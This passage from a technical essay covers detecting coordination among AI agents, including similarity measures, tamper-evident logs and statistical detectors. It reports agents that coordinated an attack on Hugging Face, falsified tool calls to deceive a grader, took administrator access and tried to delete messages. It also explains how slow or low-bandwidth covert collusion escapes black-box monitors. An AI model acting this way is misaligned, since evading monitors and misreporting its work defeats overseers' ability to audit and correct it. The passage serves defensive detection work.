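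Silva and colleagues exclude items that fewer than ten accounts use and accounts with fewer than ten relevant posts. This makes the statistics more stable for campaigns with hundreds of accounts, but it can hide coordination among a few agents. If five purchasing agents exchanged prices on a private page that nobody else visited, the first rule would delete the page from the table, along with the best evidence of a link between them.

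### A simulated influence operation

Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, tested one of these measures on language-model agents whose instructions they controlled. They simulated a social network like X with 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten of them were operators, whose task was to promote a political candidate and spread a campaign hashtag. The other 40 were ordinary users with preferences taken from real Twitter accounts, and half of these users shared the operators' political views. Nobody told the operators how to coordinate, but they received different amounts of information under three conditions:

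- **Shared goal.** Each operator knew the aim of the campaign but not who else was working on it.
- **Known teammates.** Each operator also knew which accounts belonged to the other operators.
- **Joint decisions.** Every five steps, the operators met in a private channel, reviewed their results and each proposed three measures. A separate agent ranked the most common proposals and sent the top five back to the group.

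Each condition ran ten times for 50 steps. The overlap in re-shared posts is the weighted cosine similarity described above.

| Measure | Shared goal | Known teammates | Joint decisions | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in re-shared posts | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of the agents' own posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.64 |
| Share of possible links within the group that existed | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45 to 0.47 |

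Orlando and colleagues emphasise that knowing one's teammates worked nearly as well as holding meetings. The first column may matter more to an investigator. Operators that knew nothing about each other already overlapped far more than ordinary agents did, which accounts for two thirds of the difference between ordinary agents and the operators that held meetings. High overlap could therefore show that the ten agents had the same instructions, but it would be a poor guide to whether they were also in contact, since meetings raised the overlap only from 0.27 to 0.35.

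The comparison with ordinary agents probably also makes the measure look more effective than it is. Half of the ordinary agents opposed the candidate, so as a group they had less reason to share the same posts. Ten independent supporters of the candidate might have overlapped in what they shared nearly as much as the operators with a shared goal did, but the published averages do not separate supporters from opponents.

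The campaign hashtag shows a further problem with weighting by rarity. At first only the operators knew it, so it would have identified them almost perfectly, but it lost its weight as ordinary agents made it common. The more successful a campaign is, the less its hashtag reveals about who started it, unless the investigator checks who used it first.

The simulation had no moderators, and a fifth of its agents worked for the campaign, a much higher share than on a real platform. Orlando and colleagues also ran one larger simulation with 500 agents. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that its results were consistent with those of the smaller simulations. The researchers advise platforms to focus less on individual posts and more on whether accounts share the same content and quickly reinforce each other. The simulation supports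 using these signs to find groups to examine.

### Agents that divide the work

All these methods treat similarity as the sign of coordination, but a well-organised team may try to avoid duplicating work. Suppose five agents have to check 100 glove suppliers. If each picks 20 at random, any two will have four suppliers in common on average. If they divide the list among themselves, no two will have any in common. The coordinating agents then overlap less than independent ones, so a program that links agents by overlap will not link them.

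Too little overlap can also be evidence of coordination. If two agents each pick 20 of 100 suppliers at random, the chance that they have none in common is less than 1%, and five agents that cover all 100 without repetition almost certainly worked from a shared plan. But this works only when the agents draw on a small pool. Two agents that each pick 20 of 10,000 domains at random have a 96% chance of sharing none, so a lack of overlap there is uninformative.

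An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) seems at first to demonstrate the effect. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum, asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects, and compared this swarm with agents that each searched alone. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The two groups had only 12 flaws in common.

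However, the figure of 12 compares the whole swarm with all the independent agents, so it does not show how much the swarm's members overlapped with each other. Anthropic had also told each independent agent which part of the code to search, so those agents would have overlapped little anyway. Low overlap therefore does not by itself show that agents communicated, because whoever assigns the tasks can produce it. The experiment does support the narrower point that the swarm's members divided the work without being told how, since Anthropic reports that they came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

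A second experiment offers better evidence that overlap and coordination can each occur without the other. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together and measured what share of their proposed changes ended up in the finished code and how much they worked on files that others had written. Agents on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, often edited the same files, but their changes conflicted and they abandoned most of them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted while largely staying out of each other's files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with a good deal of shared code.

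Anthropic describes the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents as hardly working together at all, yet these older models would look like the better-coordinated teams if judged by overlap alone. An agent might keep to its own files without any agreement to do so. The acceptance rate does not show whether the agents had divided the work or were simply avoiding each other, so an investigator would have to read what they wrote on the forum to find out.

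Agents can also overlap before they have agreed on anything. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same moment, and 18 of them named their branch (a separate working copy of the code) "mvp-game-loop". In a table of only these 30 agents, the name would have a weight of about 0.5, because more than half of them used it. In a population of 1,000 agents where only these 18 used it, the weight would be about 4, slightly more than the regional glove supplier's, and the name would look like evidence of a link between them.

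## What tamper-evident records add

Every method so far depends on records that somebody might have changed. Suppose the glove market's log has an entry showing that agent B read agent A's price ceiling at 10:05. An administrator, or an agent with enough access, could have added that entry at noon to frame B. They could also have removed a real entry to protect B. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable, but it doesn't prevent them and can't restore the original entries.

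### Hashes and hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short number, the data's hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 256 bits. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash, so an investigator who noted a file's hash on Monday can recompute it on Friday and, if the two match, conclude that the file has not changed.

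If each log entry were hashed separately, someone could delete an entry and its hash without leaving a trace. A hash chain makes such deletions detectable by including each entry's hash in the next one. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that decides which tools agents may use and logs every decision in such a chain. Each entry holds a sequence number, the previous entry's hash, and its own hash, computed from the previous hash, the number and the entry's content.

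Suppose the log has eight rows and someone changes row 3. The row no longer matches its hash. If the forger recomputes that hash, row 4 still contains the old one, so the forger has to change row 4 and every row after it. A program that recomputes the chain from the start will find the first break.

However, someone with full control of the log can recompute all the later rows, and the new chain will look valid. Detecting this requires a copy of the eighth row's hash in a place the forger can't change. That hash depends on every earlier row, so a single 32-byte copy is enough to reveal a change to any of the eight. *aiAuthZ* suggests keeping it in storage that doesn't allow deletion, or in a public log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) both use a blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* says a timestamping service or a transparency log may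 also work, with different assumptions about whom to trust.

An outside copy protects only the entries that existed when someone made it. If the market sends out a hash every hour on the hour, a forger who gets in at 10:40 can still rewrite every entry made since 10:00.

### Merkle trees

A chain is inconvenient when an investigator wants to check a single entry. To show that row 3 belongs to a chain of a million rows, the operator has to supply data for nearly a million later links. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter by combining hashes in pairs. For eight records, it looks like this:

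| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | One hash, computed from H1–4 and H5–8 |
| Third level | H1–4, H5–8 |
| Second level | H1–2, H3–4, H5–6, H7–8 |
| Bottom level | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 |

H1 is the hash of record 1, H1–2 is the hash of H1 and H2 together, and so on up to the root. Suppose an investigator has record 3 and a trustworthy copy of the root. The operator needs to supply only three hashes: H4, H1–2 and H5–8. The investigator then

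1. hashes record 3 to get H3,
2. combines H3 with H4 to get H3–4,
3. combines H1–2 with H3–4 to get H1–4, and
4. combines H1–4 with H5–8 to get the root.

If the result matches the trusted root, record 3 is in the tree. Those three hashes are an inclusion proof, which the investigator can check without seeing any of the other records. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

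### Signatures and split histories

A digital signature shows who vouches for a hash. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key with everyone. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A log operator regularly signs the tree's root together with the number of records and the time. This signed tree head commits the operator to everything in the log at that moment. The operator can also issue a receipt containing an inclusion proof that links a record to a signed tree head.

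A log's root changes as the log grows, so an investigator needs a way to check that the new tree still contains the old one. Suppose the investigator saved the root, H1–4, when the log had four records. When the log reaches eight records, the operator supplies H5–8, and the investigator hashes it together with the saved root. If the result matches the new root, the first four records are unchanged. The operator's part of this check is called a consistency proof. It is a single hash here because four and eight are powers of two, but other sizes can need a few more.

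An operator can still cheat by keeping two logs. It could show hospital A a log in which B read A's file, and show the investigator one in which B didn't. Each log would grow consistently, and each reader would get valid proofs. This deception is called a split view, and the two readers can detect it only by comparing what they received. If they hold different roots for the same number of records, both signed by the operator, the operator can't plausibly blame a transmission error.

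Readers who don't know each other may never compare roots, so a log can use outside witnesses. A witness checks each new tree head against the last one it saw, then signs it. It needs only the hashes, not the records. If A and the investigator both require the same witness's signature, the operator can't give them different histories unless the witness helps it cheat.

Certificate Transparency, a public system for logging the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, relies on Merkle trees. Several groups now want to adapt the same tools to AI agents.

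### Proposals for agent logs

*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) proposes a log of agents' identities. The platform that creates an agent signs an entry when it creates, suspends, reinstates, retires or revokes the agent. Platforms may log other events, but the draft requires only these. The log would help an investigator establish that agent B existed on Tuesday and which platform issued it, but it would not show what B read or bid.

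*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) specifies a format for recording what an agent did in a session. One record can contain the user's messages, the agent's replies, each tool call with its result, and the agent's reasoning where the model's provider exposes it. Another field identifies the program that made the recording, so a reader can tell whether the agent recorded itself.

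*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) makes the broadest proposal. In its example, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Finding out which agent was at fault requires the user, the agents and the services to each record their own part, with a shared identifier linking the records. An independent auditing service then signs the records and registers them in a transparency log.

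| Draft | Who signs | What it records | What a signature or receipt proves | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hood | The platform that issues the agent's identity and runs the log | Creation of an agent and changes to its status | The platform's log contains this statement at a given position | Expires 27 November 2026 |
| Birkholz and colleagues | Whoever holds the signing key for the record | Messages, tool calls and results, reasoning, system events | The key's holder signed this record, and nobody has changed it since | Expired 29 August 2026 |
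| Kühlewind and Birkholz | An auditing service separate from the agent, and optionally the participants | Requests and approvals, actions, delegations, changes in permission | The record existed with this content when the log registered it | Expires 11 March 2027 |

Hood argues that agents can't forge their own histories under this design because the platform holds the signing key. This helps when the agent is the suspect. But if investigators suspect a hospital group that runs its own platform, the group holds the key used to sign the evidence. A compromised platform could also backdate or omit entries. Hood proposes using witnesses to address this, but the draft leaves the rules for witnesses to a later version.

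The draft also contains a step that can't work as written. The platform has to log an agent's founding document under an identifier, the document's hash, but it has to insert the log's receipt into the document before computing that hash. It can only get the receipt by logging the document, which already requires the hash.

All three proposals, like Bu's, are individual drafts, not standards. When Birkholz and colleagues presented theirs at an IETF meeting in Shenzhen, they said the IETF had no standard for verifiable, cross-vendor records of agent conversations. Their draft has since expired, but Kühlewind and Birkholz still treat it as the main candidate for recording conversations between users and agents. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked for a session to form a working group on common audit records, but the IETF declined the request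 on 6 July 2026.

The number of competing designs is growing. *Agent Action Receipts* (Sahu, 2026) compares its format with five other drafts for agent records. If five hospitals choose five formats, an investigator can check each log but must still work out which entries describe the same event.

Some of the demand for such logs comes from regulation, but the drafts describe the legal requirement differently. Hood writes that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires logs with cryptographically verifiable provenance. Birkholz and colleagues quote a passage from the same article that requires only that high-risk systems technically allow events to be recorded automatically.

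### What a valid record leaves open

Even if the investigator has a receipt for the entry "B read A's price file at 10:05" and every signature and hash is correct, four questions remain unanswered.

A tamper-evident log doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was written. A faulty program could log a failed read as successful, and the log would preserve the mistake. Birkholz and colleagues state that a valid signature doesn't guarantee that a record is truthful, and that nobody can detect changes made before signing. Their draft allows signing only at set checkpoints or when the conversation ends, so a long session could leave hours in which someone could alter the record undetected.

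A hash chain reveals that someone removed row 5, because row 6 contains its hash, but it can't reveal an event that was never recorded. *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, an IETF draft from April 2026, requires omissions to be detectable, but numbering the rows achieves this only for rows that once existed. Records from another party can help. If A's file store logs that B opened a file and B's own log has no such entry, one of the two logs is wrong. Kühlewind and Birkholz rely on this kind of comparison, and they acknowledge that it fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

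Someone who steals a signing key can produce records that look exactly like the owner's. Birkholz and colleagues advise rejecting anything signed after the date of the theft. But a hospital that regrets what its agent did could falsely claim that its key was stolen before the record was signed. A receipt from an independent log limits this excuse, because it fixes the latest time at which the record could have been signed.

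A tamper-evident record may not show whether an agent intended to coordinate. It may contain the agent's reasoning, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that visible reasoning can differ from the process that produced the action. Some providers also encrypt the reasoning, so investigators need their help to read it. Even the result of an action may be uncertain. *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) treats an action's physical effect as a separate claim, which can fail on its own. For example, a record may show that an agent ordered 500 boxes of gloves even though the warehouse never sent them.

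Kühlewind and Birkholz propose attestation to answer part of the first question. The machine that makes the record supplies signed evidence of which software was running and how it was configured. An investigator can then rule out a modified recorder, though not a mistake in the approved one.

### The gain in numbers

How much a tamper-evident log adds depends on why false entries arise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that when B really receives A's data, the log contains an entry for the transfer 95% of the time. When B receives nothing, the log contains a false entry 5% of the time. In 1% of cases the recorder makes a mistake at capture, and in 4% somebody alters the log later. The likelihood ratio of an entry, here for a transfer against no transfer, is

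0.95 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 19.

If hashes and outside copies expose every later alteration, only the capture errors remain, and the ratio becomes

0.95 / 0.01 = 95.

If one in ten pairs of agents had exchanged data, an entry in the ordinary log would raise the probability that a given pair had done so from 10% to about 68%. An entry in the tamper-evident log would raise it to about 91%.

More hashing cannot raise the ratio above 95, because hashes don't correct mistakes made when entries are captured. Halving those mistakes would double the ratio to 190. The improvement also depends on how soon the log commits each entry. If a quarter of the alterations happen before the entry is committed, false entries still arise 2% of the time and the ratio is 47.5.

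A tamper-evident log strengthens the evidence from a missing entry much less than the evidence from a recorded one. If B received the data, either log lacks an entry 5% of the time. If B didn't, the ordinary log lacks one 95% of the time and the tamper-evident log 99% of the time. A missing entry therefore makes the odds of a transfer 19 times lower with the ordinary log and about 20 times lower with the tamper-evident log. The difference would be larger if some of the missing entries were later deletions that the tamper-evident log exposed. If deletions made up 3 of the 5 percentage points, finding no entry and no sign of deletion would make the odds about 50 times lower.

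These calculations assume that somebody checks the hashes and that an exposed forgery does no harm. But the investigator may learn only that the log has changed and still not know whether B read the file.

### METR's evidence from the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually frank about the weaknesses of its evidence. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days in total. They used about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a dump of more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

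METR found clear signs of falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or just over 7%. These were small tests and easy to spot. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher because its automated search missed some cases, and it couldn't rule out subtler falsifications. A tamper-evident log would not have exposed the false entries, which investigators found by reading the transcripts. The entries were already false when the system recorded them, so the log would have preserved them with valid hashes.

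The 7% can't replace the 1% capture-error rate in the example above, because it is the share of transcripts with at least one false entry. Most transcripts were very long, so the share of entries that were false must be far smaller. The errors were also not random, because in the cases METR saw, agents were trying to deceive the program they expected to grade their work. An entry that could affect an agent's grade therefore deserves more suspicion than one about routine work.

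The transcripts were also incomplete. METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the actions that posted them. It concluded that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. If that estimate rests on those 100 messages alone, it could be off by about six percentage points either way. Many gaps were accidental, because the agents' working environments sometimes reset and lost recent activity.

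A log with regular outside copies could have helped here in a limited way. The last signed tree head before a reset would show how many entries had existed, so an investigator could tell whether an entry was lost or never written. Restoring the lost text would require a backup. Neither the log nor a backup would have covered the messages that agents exchanged on other services, which METR believes were a small minority.

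Tamper-evident storage could have made the most difference for the message dump, which OpenAI collected on 20 July. OpenAI said that by then agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran the system behind the board, and could probably have edited or deleted messages. METR saw some agents try to do so earlier but saw none succeed, and it considers a significant alteration unlikely. However, it could not rule one out because it had no transcripts from the later period. If an outside party had received a hash of the board every hour from 8 July, METR could have checked each message up to the moment the agents gained control.

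Someone would have had to set this up in advance for a software package store that nobody expected to carry messages. The hashes would also have had to be out of the agents' reach from the start. According to OpenAI, a model first gained administrator access to the package system on 26 June, twelve days before the main board appeared.

As a partial substitute, METR could trace messages on the board to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. Anyone who changed a message would also have had to change those transcripts to keep the two consistent. This check depended on OpenAI, which held both sets of data, chose how to search for the transcripts and attested that they were unredacted. METR saw no sign of redaction. With signed tree heads from an outside log, METR could also have checked that OpenAI had handed over every transcript the log had registered.

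### Cost and privacy

Hashing adds little overhead. A Merkle tree for a million records contains about two million hashes, which take up 64 megabytes, and one outside copy of the root covers all the records. Full transcripts take far more space, and Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping records for at least twelve months. Operators also have to protect their signing keys, and Hood recommends dedicated hardware for this. Someone independent has to run the witnesses.

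Reading the records can cost more than keeping them. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in computing credits, largely to have AI agents search the transcripts. OpenAI provided the credits for free. The operator of a small market might keep perfect logs but be unable to afford an investigation of that size.

Agents' records can also contain passwords, patients' details and users' private requests. Deleting this material would normally break a hash chain, but *aiAuthZ* encrypts the content and computes each row's hash from a fingerprint of the content. The operator can later erase the encrypted content and keep the fingerprint, so the chain remains intact and still shows what was decided. Kühlewind and Birkholz similarly want operators to be able to register only a hash and keep the conversation elsewhere.

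A hash does not always hide the value it was computed from. If A's price ceiling is a whole number of cents below 100 euros, there are only 10,000 possibilities, and anyone can hash them all and see which one matches. The operator can prevent this by appending a long random number to the ceiling before hashing it and keeping that number secret. Even then, the registration reveals that an interaction took place and when, as Kühlewind and Birkholz note. In a market with five bidders, a rival might learn a good deal from that alone.

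### Whether missing records should count against an operator

Suppose the market's rules require each hospital to keep its agent's log, and B's hospital can't produce the entries from ten to eleven on the morning of the bids. If missing records never counted against anyone, a hospital with something to hide would be better off deleting its log than handing it over. Kühlewind and Birkholz think that missing evidence about an action is itself relevant to an audit, and they want systems to be able to record that it is missing.

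A gap in a log is stronger evidence of coordination when innocent operators rarely have one. If, to use invented numbers, 30% of coordinating hospitals and 10% of other hospitals are missing records for the crucial hour, the gap has a likelihood ratio of 3, which is weak evidence. If an outage at a shared hosting company erased that hour for everyone, the ratio is 1, and the gap isn't evidence either way. The ratio would be much higher if B's log were complete except for the five minutes in which A's file store recorded a visit from B.

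A tamper-evident log helps to separate these cases. If a signed tree head shows 1,000 entries and the hospital hands over 940, the hospital can't claim that the other 60 never existed. The hospital may still be innocent. METR's transcripts had gaps because of technical resets, and agents may try to delete messages without their operator's knowledge. A rule that treats every gap as proof of guilt would be hardest on small hospitals with unreliable systems, and could tempt them to invent the missing entries.

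The market can avoid much of this by making record-keeping a separate duty. It could then fine B's hospital for losing the log, or suspend its agent until the log works again, without finding that B coordinated with anyone. The gap should count as evidence of coordination only to the extent that the investigator can show that coordinating operators are more likely than others to have gaps in their logs.

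## Combining the signals into one finding

Suppose purchasing agents A and B share a sponsor, often act within seconds of each other, and both use a file-sharing page that few other agents visit. Each fact could have an innocent explanation. An investigator needs a way to judge how strongly the facts together suggest coordination.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

The calculation starts from the prior odds, which are the odds that A and B coordinate before the investigator considers the evidence. If one pair in 1,000 coordinates, the prior odds are 1 to 999. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

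odds after the evidence = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ratios are 20 for the common sponsor, 10 for the timing and 50 for the rare shared page. Their product is 10,000, so the odds become 10,000 to 999, and the probability that A and B coordinate is about 91%.

Simple multiplication works only if the three signals are independent, both among pairs of agents that coordinate and among pairs that don't. They aren't independent here, because the sponsor starts all its agents from one scheduler and gives them the same standard tools, which use the file-sharing page. Two of its agents would often match in both timing and resources even if they weren't coordinating.

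The investigator therefore has to compare A and B with uncoordinated pairs that also have a common sponsor. Suppose 60% of coordinating pairs match in timing, compared with 6% of all uncoordinated pairs and 40% of uncoordinated pairs with a common sponsor. Using the second comparison group instead of the first lowers the ratio from 10 to 1.5. The shared page is also weaker evidence than it first appears. If half of coordinating pairs use it, compared with 1% of all uncoordinated pairs and 25% of those with a common sponsor and matching timing, its ratio falls from 50 to 2.

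| Evidence | Ratio if treated as independent | Ratio after allowing for the scheduler and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Common sponsor | 20 | 20 |
| Timing | 10 | 1.5 |
| Rare shared page | 50 | 2 |
| Product | 10,000 | 60 |
| Probability of coordination | 91% | 6% |

The order of the evidence does not affect the result. Sponsor and timing have a combined ratio of 30, so an investigator who starts with the timing's ratio of 10 can multiply it by only 3 for the sponsor.

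Suppose the investigator also traces a data flow from A to B and assigns this evidence a ratio of 100. The product rises to 6,000 and the probability to about 86%. That ratio must also come from a comparison with uncoordinated agents of the same sponsor. It might be realistic if the investigator showed that B received A's private price ceiling, but it would be far too high for a mere path through a shared workspace. If 40% of comparable uncoordinated pairs have such a path, the ratio can't exceed 2.5, and the probability reaches only about 13%.

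Investigators will rarely have enough solved cases to estimate these ratios precisely, but they can calculate the result for a range of plausible values. If the timing ratio could be as high as 4 and the page ratio as high as 6, the probability without the data flow is between 6% and 32%, so an investigator can't honestly report 91%.

Dependence between signals also matters more for some questions than others. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for agents on the forum Moltbook that secretly had the same operator, using four signals: identical posts, activity in the same ten-minute windows, names that differ only in a final number, and replies to one's own posts. Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 showed at least one signal and 20 showed three or more. Three signals together are good evidence of a common operator, because one operator could easily produce all of them. They are weaker evidence that the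 agents coordinated, because an operator who copies one set of instructions to several agents may get similar names and posts without any joint plan.

### Turning p-values into likelihood ratios

Timing tests usually produce a p-value, and it is tempting to read a p-value of 0.01 as a likelihood ratio of 100. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, use a more careful conversion for social media accounts. If the null model is right, uncoordinated pairs are equally likely to have any p-value between 0 and 1. Coordinating pairs have small p-values more often, and under one common assumption about how much more often, the likelihood ratio is

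λ × p^(λ − 1)

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when coordination is stronger. With λ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 has a ratio of 5. No value of λ gives it a ratio above 8. An investigator who entered 100 into the calculation for A and B would overstate the timing evidence at least twelvefold.

### From pairs to groups

After calculating a ratio for every pair, the investigator can draw a graph with a point for each agent and a weighted line for each pair. The weight is the natural logarithm of the pair's combined ratio, so the investigator can add evidence together instead of multiplying it. A ratio of 20 gives a weight of about 3, a ratio of 1 gives 0, and evidence against coordination gives a negative weight. A clustering program then searches for groups with a high total weight.

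As with the shared office address, a single link can draw an outsider into a group. Suppose agents A, B and C have a weight of 3 with one another, and agent D has a weight of 3 with C but −1 with both A and B. A program that follows strong links will put D in the group, and so will one that adds up D's weights, since they total +1. But without C the total is −2, so the case against D depends entirely on its link with C, and C might be an assistant that works for two unrelated hospitals.

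The investigator can test for this by removing each agent's strongest link, much as with identifiers. D would then drop out, and the investigator would report C and D as a separate pair. But members of a real group who communicate only through a go-between would drop out too. When several agents have links to one agent but not to each other, the investigator should therefore trace what that agent told each of them.

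Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, avoid the problem of neighbours by scoring agents instead of pairs. In their main experiment, committees of three to eight agents discuss a choice between two options, and some members have secret instructions to push through the option that the evidence doesn't support. One of their methods calculates a likelihood ratio for each agent and flags those that look more like colluders than honest members, without knowing how many colluders there are. The overlap between the flagged agents and the actual colluders averaged 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. However, this method used the models' internal states, and they think it mostly identified the agents that had received the instructions. With scores from a program that read only the messages, the overlap was 0.56. A method that scores agents separately also can't use evidence that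 exists only between two agents, such as matching bid times.

The size of a group strongly affects whether a program can find it. Iannucci and colleagues give each pair a score of −ln(p) − 1, which averages 0 for uncoordinated pairs. In a population of n agents, one fast search method can detect a group of k agents if the average score within the group exceeds

√n / (k − 1)

With 1,000 agents, a group of twenty needs an average of about 1.7, equivalent to a p-value of 1 in 14 for every pair. A group of five needs 7.9, or a p-value of about 1 in 7,000 for every pair. The formula is an approximation for very large populations, so it is only a rough guide for a group of five. Searching every possible group could detect coordination from weaker evidence, but 1,000 agents form more than 8 trillion groups of five.

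Combining signals should make a group easier to find. If M independent signals are equally strong, adding their scores multiplies the coordinated pairs' average by M but the random variation only by √M. The group therefore stands out √M times as clearly, so each signal can be weaker by that factor. With seven signals, each would need only 38% of the strength required of a single signal.

Iannucci and colleagues found a smaller benefit in data on 26 known influence operations, which covered seven kinds of action, such as sharing a link or using a hashtag. A typical pair of accounts shared only one or two kinds of action, and different parts of an operation used different kinds. Adding weak signals to a strong one can dilute it. With one null model, the median score for recovering an operation's accounts (1 is perfect) was 0.69 using single kinds of action with strong signals and 0.39 using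 the sum of all seven. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sum, which had to recover nearly the whole operation from a larger population. By contrast, the survey *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) describes networks that weight several kinds of similarity and feed them to a trained classifier as significantly more precise than methods based on one kind. Training may explain the difference, since a classifier can learn to ignore a weak signal that a plain sum includes.

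A dense cluster does not by itself prove coordination. With one null model, theory predicted that 31 of the networks Iannucci and colleagues studied would be hard or impossible cases. A search program found a cluster denser than chance in 28 of them, but only 4 of those clusters contained more of the operation's accounts than a random selection would. One reason is that pairs are not independent evidence. If ten unrelated agents follow the same news feed, all 45 pairs among them will match because of that one feed.

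### Simple rules and trained scores

Some studies flag any agent that shows at least one suspicious signal, rather than estimating a probability. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) applied this rule to a platform with 174,458 agents. Its signals were very high posting volume, bursts of posts less than a second apart, duplicated content, and groups posting together. The rule labelled 66.1% of all agents as coordinated inauthentic accounts. Under such a rule, the loosest signal largely determines the result. Bursts alone flagged 98,504 agents, while posting together flagged 27. Researchers inspected 200 flagged accounts by hand and agreed with the label for 94%. But rapid posting by one agent shows that it is automated, not that it works with others.

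A trained score learns from solved cases how much each signal should count. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, designs such a detector for agents that belong to different organisations. Steganalysis means looking for statistical traces of hidden messages without decoding them. The detector is a black-box method, so it sees messages, tool calls and times but not the models' internal states or private instructions. It combines five signals:

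- **Mutual information.** The detector measures whether an agent's messages help to predict an outcome, such as which bidder wins, over many runs.
- **Identity shuffling.** It swaps the agents' identities at random and checks whether the real pattern of agents and outcomes stands out from the shuffled ones.
- **Wording.** It measures how far the choice of words departs from what is normal for the task.
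- **Timing.** It looks for regularities in the delays between messages and in the rate of actions.
- **Tool use.** It examines the order of tool calls and the values that agents enter in them.

One version of the detector uses logistic regression, which multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. A program fits the weights together on labelled examples, so if timing and tool use nearly always rise together, the weights don't count them as two separate pieces of evidence. This avoids the mistake in the 91% calculation, as long as the signals depend on each other in the training examples the same way they do in real cases.

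A trained score can also learn the wrong distinction. Mohsin and Rahman fitted a logistic regression to four superficial features: message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size. It ranked a colluder above an ordinary committee member 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure fell to 54% when they compared colluders with agents that had received the same secret instructions but refused to follow them. The regression had learned to recognise agents with secret instructions, and would have flagged those that refused. The training examples therefore need to include uncoordinated agents that resemble colluders, such as agents with a common sponsor and scheduler.

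### Setting the threshold

A score counts as an accusation only when it passes a threshold. Ghanem sets the threshold using control episodes, in which agents are known not to collude. Mohsin and Rahman use a standard formula, ranking the m control scores from lowest to highest and taking the one in position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, where α is the allowed false-positive rate. With 999 control cases and a rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score, and nine control cases lie above it. A rate of 1% requires at least 99 control cases, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999.

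This method assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed, but it requires new uncoordinated cases to resemble the control cases. Mohsin and Rahman moved a detector between committee votes and code reviews without changing its 1% threshold. The false-positive rate became 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other, although the detector still ranked cases almost perfectly. Control cases from the new task would be enough to correct the threshold, without any examples of collusion there.

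Finding control cases is harder in a real market with several principals. Ghanem's protocol creates them by running simulated groups of agents that have no reason to collude. The glove market's operator could do the same, but its simulation might never include a factory closure. If the operator used ordinary trading days instead, some might contain undetected collusion, which would raise the threshold and hide similar cases later.

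### The limit on detecting slow communication

Ghanem also argues that no black-box detector can find hidden communication if it is slow enough. The argument compares what an outsider would see with and without collusion. For any detector, the share of real cases it catches is at most

false-positive rate + √(ε / 2)

where ε is the relative entropy, a measure of how much the two sets of observations differ. Any detector raises an alarm for certain observations and not for others. The chance of an alarm can't rise by more than the total difference between the two situations, and a classical result called Pinsker's inequality limits that difference to √(ε / 2). If ε is 0.005, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% catches at most 6% of real cases, however cleverly it combines its signals.

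Agents that send less hidden information can stay closer to normal behaviour, which lowers ε. Ghanem concludes that below some rate of communication, detection is no better than chance. The inequality alone doesn't establish this cut-off, because it shows only that detection gets gradually worse as ε falls. A cut-off exists only if agents can hide some information without changing the observable pattern at all, which real agents may not manage.

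Evidence can also accumulate across sessions, because the relative entropies of independent sessions add up. Over 200 sessions at 0.005 each, ε reaches 1 and the ceiling rises from 6% to about 72%, although an actual detector might do much worse. Ghanem suggests carrying evidence over from one session to the next. The investigator must then recognise the same agent in every session, which is difficult if its sponsor keeps changing its identifier.

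Some agreements need very little communication. If five bidders agree to win in a fixed order, seven bits are enough to specify one of the 120 possible orders, and they need no messages after that. A search for hidden messages would have almost nothing to find, but the same five winners would recur in the same order. Investigators should therefore test the auction results as well as what the agents wrote.

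### Measured results

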